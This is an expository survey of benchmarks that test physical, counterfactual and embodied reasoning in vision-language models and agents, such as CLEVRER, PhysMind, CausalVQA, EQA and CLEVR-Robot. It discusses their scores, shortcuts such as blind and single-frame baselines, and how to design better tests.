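This would expose the elimination shortcut in the question about what the sphere will touch. Suppose a model writes that the sphere is 10 centimeters from the cylinder and will roll 5 centimeters, and then answers "the cylinder". The answer is correct for the smooth tabletop, but a sphere that rolled only 5 centimeters would not reach the cylinder.

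The main test has 200 generated diagrams from 17 areas of school physics, including collisions, pulleys and circuits. The last column below is calculated from the other two:

| Model | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid account | All questions with a correct answer and a valid account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 18% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 24% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 31% | 43% |
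| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42% | 42% | 24% |

The checking program makes mistakes too. It identifies directions partly by looking for words like "right" and "downward", so it may reject a correct account with unusual wording. Measured against human judgments of 400 accounts, it had an F1 score of 0.78 for errors in the predicted change and 0.82 for errors in the initial state. The large differences between models are probably real, but the 18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 is only an estimate.

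Bourigault also tried to find out which step caused the errors. Giving GPT-4o the correct initial state raised its accuracy by only 2 points, but adding the correct change raised it by another 19, so its main difficulty was predicting the change. The same information lowered Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy, by 9 points for the state and another 13 for the change. Bourigault suggests that it disrupted the model's own internal checks. Another possibility is that these prompts asked only for an answer, which left the model less room to work it out. This method cannot yet separate perception errors from prediction errors in strong models.

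A model's written account may not reflect how it reached its answer, and Bourigault does not claim that it does. Checking the account is still useful to someone who will act on it, for example by passing the predicted state to a robot's planner. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on pairs of valid and slightly altered accounts reduced the share of its correct answers with an invalid account from 42 to 25 percent and raised its accuracy by 2 points.

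### When only the observer moves

Some what-if questions change only the viewpoint and leave the scene as it is. The cube is to the left of the sphere, but it would be to the right when seen from the other side of the table, and in front when seen from the left end of the row. These answers follow from geometry and would be the same in both imaginary worlds.

Vellamcheti, Kothapalli and colleagues (2026), in *CVT-Bench*, tested this ability with 11,833 questions about 100 CLEVR-style scenes and 100 real rooms. A model sees one view and has to give the relations between objects from other angles. The researchers scored the relations with F1, and also checked whether all of a model's answers about a scene could be true of a single arrangement. If a model puts the cube left of the sphere both from the front and from directly behind, no arrangement fits. The table shows percentages for the CLEVR-style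 pictures:

| Model | One scene per prompt: F1 | One scene per prompt: consistent scenes | Many scenes per prompt: F1 | Many scenes per prompt: consistent scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.2 | 97 | 68.2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.3 | 63 | 77.8 | 38 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 73.3 | 7 | 54.3 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.0 | 8 | 45.9 | 0 |

"Many" means 20 scenes, except for GPT-5.2, which got 10 because its longer replies were cut off. Having fewer scenes may explain its smaller decline. On a subset of scenes, Gemini's F1 rose from 69.5 to 88.3 when the researchers replaced the other scenes with irrelevant text of the same length, so prompt length was not the main problem.

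Models had the most trouble with quarter turns, where left and right become front and behind. This affects tests of actions because a robot's camera often moves while the robot works. In ENACT, for example, a model may be able to predict what opening a refrigerator does but still fail to recognize the kitchen from a new angle. A designer who wants to test only the effects of actions should keep the camera still or add some questions in which only the camera moves.

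### Showing the consequence in a video

Video generators can answer a what-if question by showing the outcome. *WorldExam* (Yang, Shang et al., 2026) gave 20 of them a starting picture and an instruction, such as moving a person forward. The person should climb any stairs ahead. A loose object in the way should move on contact, a flexible one should bend, and a rigid one should block the path.

The instruction never mentions these reactions. Yang and colleagues point out that the prompts in several earlier tests of video generators describe the expected effect, as CLEVR_HYP's sentences do. They also had people discard starting pictures that already showed the outcome.

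WorldExam's 1,474 cases cover reactions, camera control, control of a person or object, and whether a place looks the same when the camera returns to it. Generators that take keyboard-like commands moved the person or object more precisely, but the surroundings often didn't respond. Those that take written prompts produced better interactions but followed complex instructions less faithfully. Generators that accept only camera movements could not attempt the interaction tasks, so Yang and colleagues scored them separately instead of counting this as failure. No generator did consistently well across a broad range of tasks.

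Elimination helps a model less when it has to generate a video than when it answers a multiple-choice question, but a bad video is harder to interpret than a wrong answer. If a cushion stays flat when someone sits on it, the generator may have no rule for how cushions respond, or it may be unable to draw a dented one. WorldExam scores visual quality separately, but this helps only a little, because a generator can produce sharp, stable pictures and still be bad at drawing a cushion as it dents. In ENACT, Wang and colleagues had models reorder existing pictures, partly to avoid this problem.

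## Asking about motion, causes and alternatives in video

A benchmark designer who uses still pictures has to describe any motion in words, which may reveal the result. A video can show the motion, and it also lets the designer ask why something happened, what will happen after the last frame, and what would have happened without one of the objects.

*CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) builds a test of this kind from collisions. Each of its 20,000 videos lasts five seconds and shows cubes, spheres and cylinders sliding across a tabletop and hitting one another. The objects have CLEVR's colors, shapes and materials, and they are all the same size, which keeps them from bouncing upward. No two objects in a video look alike, so a phrase like "the red metal cube" identifies exactly one.

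To create a scene, a program starts with one moving object and adds another whose position and speed will make it hit the first. It repeats this to produce chains of collisions. A physics engine then simulates seven seconds of motion. The video shows the first five seconds, and the last two are withheld to provide the answers to questions about what happens next.

### Four kinds of question

| Kind | Example | Questions |
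|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | How many metal objects are moving when the video ends? | 219,918 |
| Explanatory | Which of these is responsible for the sphere's collision with the cube? | 33,811 |
| Predictive | Which event will happen next? | 14,298 |
| Counterfactual | Without the gray object, which event will happen? | 37,253 |

Yi and colleagues excluded questions that ask only about an object's fixed properties, such as its color, because a single frame would be enough to answer them. Descriptive questions have one-word answers. The other questions come with up to four options, and a system has to judge each option right or wrong. Per-option accuracy is the share of options it judges correctly, and per-question accuracy is the share of questions on which it judges every option correctly. A system that guesses at random on questions with four options will, on average, be right on half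 the options but on only one question in 16.

Predictive and counterfactual questions test dynamics because their answers depend on how objects slide and bounce. Explanatory questions require less, because CLEVRER counts one collision as responsible for another if a chain of events leads from the earlier to the later, each sharing an object with the next. A system can trace that chain in the video without being able to predict any motion. If a cube barely brushes a sphere that then hits a cylinder, the brush counts as responsible even if the sphere would have hit the cylinder anyway.

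The table shows per-question accuracy in percent. MAC is the network that processes a question in attention steps, and this version also applies attention over video frames. Aloe is a later network.

| | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.2 | 8.1 | 25.5 | 10.3 |
| Network without the video | 34.7 | 13.6 | 23.2 | 3.1 |
| MAC | 85.6 | 12.5 | 16.5 | 13.7 |
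| MAC with objects marked and labeled | 86.4 | 22.3 | 42.9 | 25.1 |
| NS-DR | 88.1 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 42.2 |
| Aloe | 94 | 96 | 87 | 75 |

MAC had scored 98.9 percent on CLEVR, and it could evidently still recognize objects and events in a video, but it did little better than random choice on counterfactual questions. Its average across all of CLEVRER's questions would be about 65 percent, which would hide this weakness because 72 percent of the questions are descriptive.

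The 25.5 percent baseline for predictive questions is too low, though. A program that gave the same verdict on every option was right on exactly 50 percent of predictive options but on none of the questions, so each question must have one right option and one wrong one. Picking one of the two at random would therefore score 50 percent. MAC fell below even the 25.5 percent baseline because it gave both options the same verdict in about 69 percent of cases.

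### Adding a dynamics predictor

Yi and colleagues concluded that these networks had no component for predicting motion, so they built NS-DR (Neuro-Symbolic Dynamic Reasoning), which includes one. It extends NS-VQA from single images to video frames.

The new part is a learned dynamics predictor. It represents the scene as a graph, where each node holds one object's recent positions and appearance, and links between nodes carry the effects of contact. It predicts the next moment from the last few, then uses that prediction as input for the one after. For a predictive question, it continues the simulation past the end of the video. For a counterfactual question, it predicts how the other objects would have moved without the named one. The program then searches the predicted events for the collision described in each option.

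NS-DR did much better than MAC on all three kinds of causal question, but it answered only 42.2 percent of the counterfactual ones correctly. Yi and colleagues attribute the low score to the length of the predictions. If an object's predicted path is slightly off, the object will leave a collision at the wrong angle and may then miss the next object.

Later systems did far better. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 16 tests, reports that Aloe reached 75 percent on counterfactual questions, and that other trained models reached 78 percent on those and 93 percent on predictive questions.

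Such scores, unlike a perfect CLEVR score, are good evidence that a model has learned how objects move in CLEVRER's world. They don't show that it could work out the dynamics of another world, because the 10,000 training videos come from the same simulator as the test videos, and a network can learn one set of rules and apply it to every video. Melnik and colleagues distinguish properties that a single frame shows, such as size, from those that appear only over time, such as speed, and those that appear only when objects interact, such as mass. They list no property of the last kind for CLEVRER, so a model never has to watch a collision to find out which object is heavier.

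To tell the two abilities apart, a designer could change the friction or masses only in the test videos, and include enough motion in each video for a viewer to notice the change.

### Rebuilding the video as a simulation

General-purpose VLMs can take CLEVRER without training on it. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMind*, tested several on 1,000 of its videos, leaving out the descriptive questions. They compared them with their own system, PhysMind, in which a VLM uses other software to rebuild the video as a simulation and then answers from the simulation. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Asking the World*, tried a newer system of this kind, ATW, on the same questions. The figures are per-question percentages:

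| | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 7.2 | 25.4 | 9.8 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash without the video | 27.0 | 24.7 | 10.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.3 | 42.7 | 16.6 | 34.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.2 | 85.7 | 51.3 | 67.2 |
| PhysMind | 77.0 | 67.0 | 70.6 | 72.6 |
| ATW | 83.9 | 88.6 | 75.2 | 80.8 |

The blind model beat random choice only on explanatory questions, perhaps partly because CLEVRER counts an object as responsible for any collision it takes part in. An option that names one of the colliding objects is therefore correct whatever the video shows.

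PhysMind and ATW both use Gemini 3 Flash as their VLM, so the simulation and its supporting tools account for the large improvement over that model. In PhysMind, a segmentation tool first outlines and tracks every object, and the VLM records each one's color, material and shape. Other tools estimate distances, build a 3D model of each object, and recover its position and orientation in every frame.

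PhysMind then fits the dynamics. The laws of motion are already in its code, so it only has to find the numbers: each object's starting speed and friction, the ratio of the masses in each collision, and the bounciness of the collision, *e*, which runs from 0 to 1. Between collisions, a sliding object slows at a constant rate until it stops. If an object of mass m₁ and speed v hits a resting object of mass m₂ head-on, PhysMind's collision rule gives the speeds afterwards as

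v₁ = v · (m₁ − e·m₂)/(m₁ + m₂)

v₂ = v · (1 + e)·m₁/(m₁ + m₂)

Suppose the blue sphere hits the stationary green cylinder at 30 centimeters per second and bounces back at 10.5, and the cylinder moves off at 13.5. The two objects approach each other at 30 centimeters per second and separate at 24, so the coefficient of restitution, e, is 24/30, or 0.8. The sphere's velocity changes by 40.5 and the cylinder's by 13.5, so the cylinder is three times as heavy. Doubling both masses would leave every speed the same, so we can work out the ratio of the masses from the video, but not the masses themselves.

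Tracked positions contain errors, so PhysMind searches for the numbers that bring the simulated paths closest to the tracked ones over the whole video. For long sequences with many collisions, it starts with the first frames and gradually adds later ones.

To answer a counterfactual question, PhysMind deletes the relevant object from the simulation, keeps the fitted values for the remaining objects, and recalculates every collision. Deleting an object is an intervention in Pearl's sense, and it is the only edit PhysMind can make.

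Running the simulation matters most for counterfactual questions. On 100 of the videos, Yang and colleagues let the VLM read the recovered paths but not run the simulation. Its accuracy on counterfactual questions fell from 71.9 to 16.2 percent, while its accuracy on predictive questions hardly changed. A VLM can extend a path that an object is already following without simulating it, but the paths in the video give little information about collisions that never took place.

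PhysMind's lower score on prediction may be due more to its default simulation length than to errors in its simulated physics. Its per-option accuracy was 82.3 percent. Assuming again that each question had one correct option, PhysMind gave both options the same answer in about 31 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for GPT-5.5. When its answers differed, it was right about 97 percent of the time. By default, PhysMind extends the video by only 20 percent, or one second, while CLEVRER withholds the next two seconds. If the correct event happens in the last of those seconds, the simulation will not include it, and PhysMind will reject both options.

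GPT-5.5 received only eight still frames from each video, while Gemini received the video itself, so GPT-5.5's scores probably understate what it can do. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which neither study tested.

ATW's simulator can also handle cloth, ropes, fluids and soft objects. An agent decides how to model each scene and revises its choice if the simulation doesn't match the video. For example, it can replace a rigid model with a soft one if an object visibly deforms. To fit the simulation's numerical values, ATW tries many random combinations, keeps the best, and draws new ones near them.

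On ContPhy, a 2024 test with fluids and other deformable materials, ATW scored 70.6 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 67.0. GPT-5.5 did better on the counterfactual questions, with 69.5 percent against 63.0. ATW's lead was much larger on 60 real videos of billiards, bouncing balls and toy cars, where it scored 71.7 percent against 43.3. Zeng and colleagues recorded these short tabletop scenes themselves, and the physics in them is close to what a simulator already contains. A video of someone packing a suitcase would be much harder to rebuild in a simulator.

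### Properties that only motion reveals

Physion++, a 2023 test, requires a model to infer a hidden property from one part of a video and use it in another. In one kind of scene, a ball rolls into an object, and the result shows how heavy the object is. A curtain then hides the scene while the objects change places. When it lifts, another collision is about to happen. The video stops before the outcome, and the model has to say whether a red object will touch a yellow one. Other scenes depend on friction or bounciness instead of weight.

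Yang and colleagues used 384 of these videos. GPT-5.5 answered 58.1 percent correctly and PhysMind 59.6 percent, compared with 49.0 percent for random choice. PhysMind's lead is six videos, too few to show that it is better.

The videos form 192 matched pairs. In each pair, the objects start the final part from the same positions, but the hidden property differs and so does the outcome. As with VQA v2's paired images, a system that ignores the difference will usually get one of the two wrong. GPT-5.5 got both right in 22.4 percent of pairs, compared with 22.9 percent for random choice, so it appears to have learned nothing from the motion.

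The scores imply that GPT-5.5 got both videos right in 43 pairs, got both wrong in 12, and gave the same answer to both in the remaining 137. Guessing would get both wrong about as often as both right, so GPT-5.5 detected some evidence of the hidden property but did not use it in most pairs. Anyone who reports paired scores should give all three numbers.

Hidden properties are hard for PhysMind as well, because it has to measure them from imperfect paths. Friction appears as a slight loss of speed over a few frames, and a small error in estimating it can change whether PhysMind predicts that an object will stop short of its target. On CLEVRER, 92 percent of PhysMind's errors in a sample of 117 arose while it was building the simulation, before it tried to answer.

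Models might fail because they misperceive the scene. Bagdonaviciute and Vineet (2025), in *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models*, asked six models extra questions about the videos in Physion++ and its predecessor, Physion. Some tested perception, such as which object was moving toward the goal, while the physics questions tested motion and spatial relations. When models passed all the perception questions for a video, they were at most 3.4 points more accurate on its main question, and two of the six were less accurate. For the physics questions, the difference ranged from −3.7 to 11.5 points.

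Bagdonaviciute and Vineet take this as a sign that models often answer correctly for the wrong reasons. But most of the models scored close to 50 percent on the main question, so many of their correct answers must have been lucky guesses, and a lucky guess doesn't make a model any more likely to pass the extra questions. The comparison would be more informative with models that do well on the main task.

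### Questions about real videos

Simulators provide exact answers, but their scenes are simple. *CausalVQA* (Foss, Evans and colleagues, 2025) instead uses recordings that people made with head-mounted cameras while cooking, climbing, repairing bicycles and playing sports. Annotators wrote descriptive, counterfactual, hypothetical, anticipation and planning questions about the recordings, and language models helped write the wrong answer choices.

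Each question has two versions with the same correct answer, but the wrong options are reworded and the order of the options is changed. Foss and colleagues deleted a question if a language model answered both versions correctly without the video, which removed about 39 percent of the questions. Human reviewers then removed more than half of the rest. The final test has 793 questions, each with five options, about clips that last 25 seconds on average.

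The usual score gives a model credit only if it answers both versions of a question correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best result, 61.7 percent, while people scored 84.8 percent. This comparison overstates the gap because each person saw only one version of a question, so the human score is the percentage of single answers that were correct. Gemini answered 71.6 percent of single versions correctly, which is about 13 points below people rather than 23. Gemini also ran without its reasoning mode, on ten frames per clip, and it is now an old model.

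A question's category does not guarantee that it tests dynamics. One of CausalVQA's counterfactual questions asks whether another ball is available if the player's ball gets away. The answer, a ball on the floor near the wall, is visible in a single frame. Many anticipation questions ask where a person will move next, which depends on habits and intentions as much as on physics.

*PhysBench* (Chow, Mao and colleagues, 2025) is broader, with 10,002 questions about images and videos from the web, simulators and the researchers' own recordings. The questions cover the properties and relations of objects, the scene (including light and camera movement), and events such as collisions and pouring. People scored 95.9 percent. GPT-4o, the best model Chow and colleagues tested in 2024, scored 49.5 percent. Guessing among the four options would give 25 percent.

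PhysBench also provides some evidence that ordinary image tests can't replace tests of physical knowledge. A larger version of the open model VILA-1.5 did about 7 percent better than a smaller one on common question-answering tests, but it scored lower on PhysBench, with 32.9 percent compared to 34.1 percent. The drop is small, and the comparison covers only one family of models.

### Checking whether a test needs the video

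A blind baseline shows whether a question needs any picture. A video test needs another check, in which the system receives only one frame. If it does as well with one frame as with the whole video, the score says nothing about motion. Foss and colleagues ran this check with the last frame of each clip:

| Who answered | What they were given | Single versions right | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
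| People | video | 84.8% | not measured |
| People | last frame | 71.8% | not measured |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | video | 59.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | last frame | not reported | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, a language model | text only | not reported | 25.1% |

When shown a single frame, people lost only 13 points, so they could answer most of the questions without seeing anything move, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 27 points. The result of a single-frame check therefore depends on who or what is tested, and a weak model's failure does not prove that a question needs video. Foss and colleagues point out that the end of a clip often reveals what a person will do next, whatever came before. Such shortcuts are hard to remove from recordings of everyday activities.

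The choice of frame also matters, because the last frame may not show the object that the question is about. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, note that one well-chosen frame is often enough for NExT-QA, a set of causal and other questions about real videos. A stricter check would try several frames from each clip and count a question as answerable from one frame if any of them reliably leads to the right answer. The answer has to be right repeatedly because the chance of a lucky guess grows with the number of frames tried.

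Their own experiment shows how much information real videos repeat across frames. They trained small models to name the frame and region behind each step of their reasoning, then blacked out those regions. On CLEVRER, this turned 9.7 percent of correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 4.5 percent when they blacked out areas of equal size elsewhere. On NExT-QA, the figures were 2.3 and 2.1 percent. The models usually named regions in two of the 16 frames, but the objects were visible in about 14, so the hidden information was still available in other frames. When the researchers covered the objects in every frame, 10.2 percent of answers changed, compared with 5.5 percent for the comparison areas.

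A model can also fail to use the frames it has. In Chow and colleagues' experiments, three open models did about as well on PhysBench with one frame as with many. Either the questions they could answer didn't need motion, or the models couldn't use it. People's scores on single frames would help decide between these explanations, but PhysBench doesn't include them.

Earlier models had this problem too. *VILMA* (Kesen, Pedrotti and colleagues, 2024) tested models on pairs of sentences such as "At the end, the paper is folded" and "At the end, the paper is unfolded". Models trained on video did no better than models trained only on still images. *VILMA* also included an easier question about each clip, such as whether someone was folding paper or laundry. Scores fell considerably when an answer counted only if the model also got the easier question right.

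Designers can rule out single-frame answers by building minimal video pairs, which are nearly identical videos with opposite answers. IntPhys, an early test of intuitive physics that was followed by IntPhys 2 in 2025, uses sets of four videos. In one set, a screen hides part of the scene for a while. In the two possible videos, the number of objects stays the same, at one or two. In the two impossible videos, one object becomes two or two become one. Both kinds of video can start or end with either number, so a system has to compare the beginning with the end to tell possible videos from impossible ones.

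Melnik and colleagues report that, in the IntPhys events that test whether objects persist, people misjudged 18 percent when the impossible moment was visible and 30 percent when a screen hid it. The best of the original baseline models had error rates of 33 percent and 50 percent, the second of which is no better than guessing.

### What watching leaves undetermined

Some questions about a video can't be answered from the video, however well a system analyzes it. PhysMind's fitting method makes these limits clear. Collisions can be used to infer only ratios of masses, and only for objects connected by a chain of contacts. If the cube hits the sphere and two other objects collide at the far end of the table, the video does not show whether the cube is heavier than either of those two. It also shows little about the friction of an object that never moves.

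These gaps matter most for counterfactual questions. Removing an object can make two others collide that never touched in the original video, and the result depends on their mass ratio, which nobody has observed. PhysMind estimates this ratio from general knowledge about materials and the values it fitted for similar-looking objects. This works in CLEVRER, where appearance is a good guide to mass, but it would fail with two identical-looking boxes if only one were full.

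CoPhy, one of the tests in Melnik and colleagues' survey, is designed to provide the evidence needed to answer. A system gets a video of objects falling or colliding, then a single picture of the same objects in slightly different positions, and has to predict where they will end up. Masses and friction vary between examples and can't be seen in the picture, so the system has to infer them from the video. The test with two imaginary worlds is similar: a model is shown a few pushes and has to predict the result of a new one. The designers' own network predicted the final positions in CoPhy better than people did, although the score measures exact coordinates, which people rarely need to estimate.

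CoPhy works because its designers chose what the viewer would see. An ordinary recording may never include the event that would reveal a hidden property. For example, a video of two identical boxes standing on a shelf might never show which one is full, but someone in the room could find out by lifting them.

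## Testing a system that acts

Some tests let the system, usually called an agent, act on the scene, for example by lifting a box. The agent's actions determine what it sees next, and its mistakes last. If it knocks a box off the shelf, the box stays on the floor until the episode (one attempt at the task) ends. The designer has to decide where each episode starts, how many actions the agent may take, and what counts as success.

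### Looking for the answer in a simulated house

Das, Datta and colleagues (2017), in *Embodied Question Answering*, put an agent at a random place in a simulated house and asked it questions such as "What color is the car?" The agent had only its own camera view and no map, so it had to find the car first. As in CLEVR, functional programs generated the questions. The first version of the dataset, EQA, had over 5,000 questions in more than 750 houses, and no test house appeared in training. Each action moved the agent up to 25 centimeters or turned it 9 degrees, and the agent could take at most 100 actions.

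Das and colleagues scored navigation and answering separately. They started the agent 10, 30 or 50 actions away from the object and measured how far from it the agent stopped. They also had the agent rank 172 possible answers and recorded the average rank of the correct one. Their best navigator stopped 0.46 meters from the object after the shortest trips and 2.74 meters away after the longest. The correct answer's average rank rose only from 3.09 to 3.25, so finding the object apparently made little difference to the answer.

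In *IQA* (Gordon, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2017), the agent can also open and close things. The dataset, IQUAD V1, has over 75,000 questions about 30 simulated kitchens, and five of those kitchens appear only in the test. The agent can open a cabinet only if it is in view and within a meter. The episode ends when the agent answers.

How much an agent must search depends on the question. As *What Should I Do Now?* (2019) explains, "Is there a mug in the microwave?" requires checking only the microwave, while "Is there a mug in the room?" may require checking the fridge and every drawer as well. An agent can answer "yes" to the second question as soon as it sees a mug, but "no" is justified only after a complete search. If the agent is allowed only a few actions, it is therefore hard to tell a justified "no" from a guess.

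### Guessing without looking

*Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) tested a method that never enters the house. It looks up the most similar question in the training data and gives the most common answer to it. The table compares its accuracy on EQA, in percent, with that of two agents that Das and colleagues had built:

| Method | Start 10 actions away | Start 30 actions away | Start 50 actions away |
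|---|---|---|---|
| PACMAN, an early agent | 50.2 | 42.3 | 40.8 |
| NMC, a later agent | 53.6 | 46.2 | 44.3 |
| Most similar training question | 48.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| Most common answer overall | 17.2 | 17.2 | 17.2 |

The method without a camera won except on the shortest trips. By then EQA had grown to 8,985 questions, and all but six of the 933 test questions also occurred in training. Das and colleagues had removed questions with very predictable answers, such as which room the refrigerator is in, but their filter was not strict enough. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, found that half the answers to "What color is the bathtub?" were "grey".

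The views did help when the agent was in the right place. Thomason and colleagues gave a model the last five images from the correct route, and it scored 64.0 percent, compared with 48.8 percent when it had only the question. On IQUAD V1, the question-only model scored 41.7 percent, the same as guessing, because Gordon and colleagues had arranged a kitchen for every possible answer to each question. An interactive test needs this balancing as much as one that uses photographs, because letting an agent move around does not remove language priors.

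Tasks that require acting can also have shortcuts. In another task, agents followed written directions through real homes. In unfamiliar homes, an agent without images reached the goal in 22.1 percent of episodes, against 19.6 percent for the full model. The routes had regularities, such as rarely turning left just after turning right, and an agent could learn these without seeing anything. When the agents instead trained on routes they had chosen themselves, the full model did better, with 21.8 percent against 13.9 percent for the agent without images. Thomason and colleagues recommend testing every agent once without the images and once without the language.

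*Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019) reports that the question-only method gave the best answers on EQA but navigated no better than chance, and it treats good navigation as a reason to trust an agent's answers. Good navigation only partly justifies that trust, since an agent can reach a bathtub and still answer "grey" because that answer was common in training.

### Right answers from an agent that never arrived

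In November 2026, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Answering Without Arriving*, measured this problem directly. Their agent looks for an object in a simulated house and then answers multiple-choice questions about what there was to see on the way, such as whether a sink came into view before a houseplant. They kept the 800 questions the same and changed only what the model, Qwen3-VL-4B, received:

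| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer options only | 39.0% |
| Question, options and the name of the target room | 45.4% |
| Question, options and the views from its own exploration | 45.5% |
| Question, options and selected views from the correct route | 57.4% |

The exploring agent never reached its target in 200 episodes, although every command it gave was valid. It traveled about one meter on average. Guessing would give 33.0 percent accuracy. The agent's accuracy is unimpressive compared with the score of the same model without images, although it looks respectable on its own.

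The test's rules contributed to the failure. An episode ended after eight consecutive steps without a change of position, even if the agent was turning to look around. This rule ended 172 of the 200 episodes. The agent also chose each action from its current view alone, with no record of earlier steps. Qwen3-VL-4B is a small open model, so these results do not show how a frontier model would do.

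The questions were about the correct route, even if the agent took a different one. If the agent entered one room but the correct route passed through four, "one" was a wrong answer to "How many different rooms did the robot enter during its run?" Designers who want to test an agent's memory should ask about what that agent saw.

Even the condition that supplied the correct views allowed a shortcut. On questions about the number of rooms, the number of images supplied equaled the right answer in 69 of 116 cases, so counting the images would score 59.5 percent, compared with the model's 68.1 percent. On questions about whether an object had gone out of view by the end, the supplied images often left out the end, and the model scored higher with its own views (61.8 percent) than with the supposedly ideal ones (39.6 percent).

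OpenEQA, a 2024 test that uses photorealistic scans, has one setting in which a system answers from a record of past observations and another in which it explores. The first is closer to a video test because the system doesn't choose its views. Anyone who quotes an OpenEQA score should say which setting it comes from.

### Pushing objects: CLEVR-Robot

In their comparison of datasets, Suglia and colleagues use separate columns for moving to see more and for changing the environment. An EQA agent changes only its own position, so EQA does not test how objects respond to a push.

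*Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLEVR-Robot, which tests a system that acts by combining CLEVR's language with a physics simulator. In the standard version, five colored spheres lie on a surface, and the agent has 40 possible actions because it can push any sphere in one of eight directions. In a version that works from images, the agent picks one of 100 places to push instead of an object, which gives it 800 possible actions.

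The goals are CLEVR-style statements about the scene, and a program checks after every push whether the goal statement is true. The agent earns a reward only if the statement has just become true. Suppose the goal is to have a cyan ball behind the green sphere, and the ball starts in front. The first push moves the ball back but not past the sphere, so the reward is 0. The second push moves it behind the sphere, and the reward is 1. If the ball had started behind the sphere, the agent could have succeeded without doing anything. Kaur, Jiang and Liang (2021), in *Ask & Explore*, therefore made sure at every reset that the goal was not already met. Their episodes ended when the agent reached the goal or ran out of steps.

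Jiang and colleagues trained an agent on 70 percent of 600 instructions and counted how many it completed in 100 pushes. It averaged 21.5 on both the training instructions and the remaining 30 percent, while random pushing completed about 0.2. In a harder version, every test instruction had the word "red" in its first half, and no training instruction did. The agent averaged 20.1 on the training instructions and 8.1 on the test instructions, so it handled some new combinations but far from all.

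Longer tasks, such as ordering all the objects by color, reward the agent only when everything is in place. Standard learning methods made little progress on this in Kaur and colleagues' experiments, because an agent that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. The agent did much better when the researchers added a small reward for each push that changed the answer to a question about the scene, such as whether a green ball was left of the red one.

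An agent can still succeed in CLEVR-Robot without predicting how far a ball will roll. With 100 pushes, it can nudge the blue sphere toward the green cylinder, look, and nudge again until they touch. This works equally well on the smooth tabletop and on felt. With only one push, the agent has to know whether the sphere will roll 30 centimeters or 5. To test prediction, a designer should allow only a few pushes, since allowing more tests whether the agent can correct its errors.

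### Uncovering hidden objects: CLEVR-AVR

*PhysVLM-AVR* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) introduced CLEVR-AVR, a benchmark in which some objects are behind or underneath others. At each step, a model can answer the question or choose one of five to eight actions, such as picking up an object or moving the camera. Three to five of these actions are distractors that would reveal little useful information. Some questions take four to six steps.

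Zhou and colleagues also recorded similar episodes on real tabletops as training data. In one of them, the question is whether any object on the table or in its drawer is the same size as a small white block and further back:

| Step | What the agent can see | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a lime blocks part of the view, and the drawer is closed | move the lime to the left |
| 2 | the area behind the lime, but not the inside of the drawer | open the drawer |
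| 3 | the drawer is empty | answer the question |

The system could also have grasped a purple block, but that would have revealed nothing relevant. Answering at step 2 would have been premature even if the answer had been right.

CLEVR-AVR has three scores. The first is how often a model correctly judges whether the opening view is sufficient. The second is the share of its decisions that reveal something relevant, which the simulator can check. The third is the accuracy of its final answers. The figures are percentages:

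| Model | Judges the opening view correctly | Decisions that reveal something | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4 | 50.8 | 45.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.2 | 31.3 | 30.2 |
| PhysVLM-AVR-3B, trained for the task | 90.5 | 29.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.9 | 3.7 | 2.6 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models can learn to notice missing information more easily than they can learn to get it. But the first column is weak evidence of noticing, because a model that always acts first will score well on it if most scenes start with something important hidden. The results also include no random-choice or human baseline, and all these models are now old.

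Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 2.6 percent, which is lower than guessing should produce when some of the questions are yes/no. Presumably the test gives no credit for a lucky answer from an insufficient view, which would be a good rule, or the model often failed to reply in the required form, which would make the score a poor measure of reasoning.

Actions in CLEVR-AVR change the scene mostly to reveal hidden objects. A model has to know that lifting a cube will expose what is behind it, which is true whether or not the cube slides when pushed.

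### Rules that the agent has to discover

ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. Knowledge of rubber and metal helps little, because the games have their own rules. A low score is hard to interpret, because the player may have misread the screen, misunderstood a rule, or never worked out the goal.

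A designer can test discovery more narrowly by changing the dynamics between practice and evaluation. In CLEVR-Robot, for example, an agent could practice where rubber slides and then take the test, with the same goals, where metal slides. Suppose the agent reaches 80 percent of goals in the old world and 30 percent in the new one. After five free pushes in the new world, it reaches 65 percent. It has then recovered

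(65 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 0.7

or 70 percent of what it lost. As a control, another copy of the agent should get its five free pushes in the old world before taking the test in the new one. If it also reaches 65 percent, the improvement did not come from learning the new rule. The budget for each goal has to be small here too, since an agent with plenty of pushes can succeed by trial and error in either world.

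### Finding out where an agent fails

An agent may fail because it misperceives the scene, mispredicts what its actions will do, or plans badly. One way to tell these apart is to repair them one at a time and see when the score rises:

1. Give the agent a correct list of the objects and their positions at every step.
2. Also give it the correct next state for each action it could take. The designer can get these by copying the simulator and trying each action on the copy.
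3. Also give it a correct plan, so that it only has to carry out the steps.

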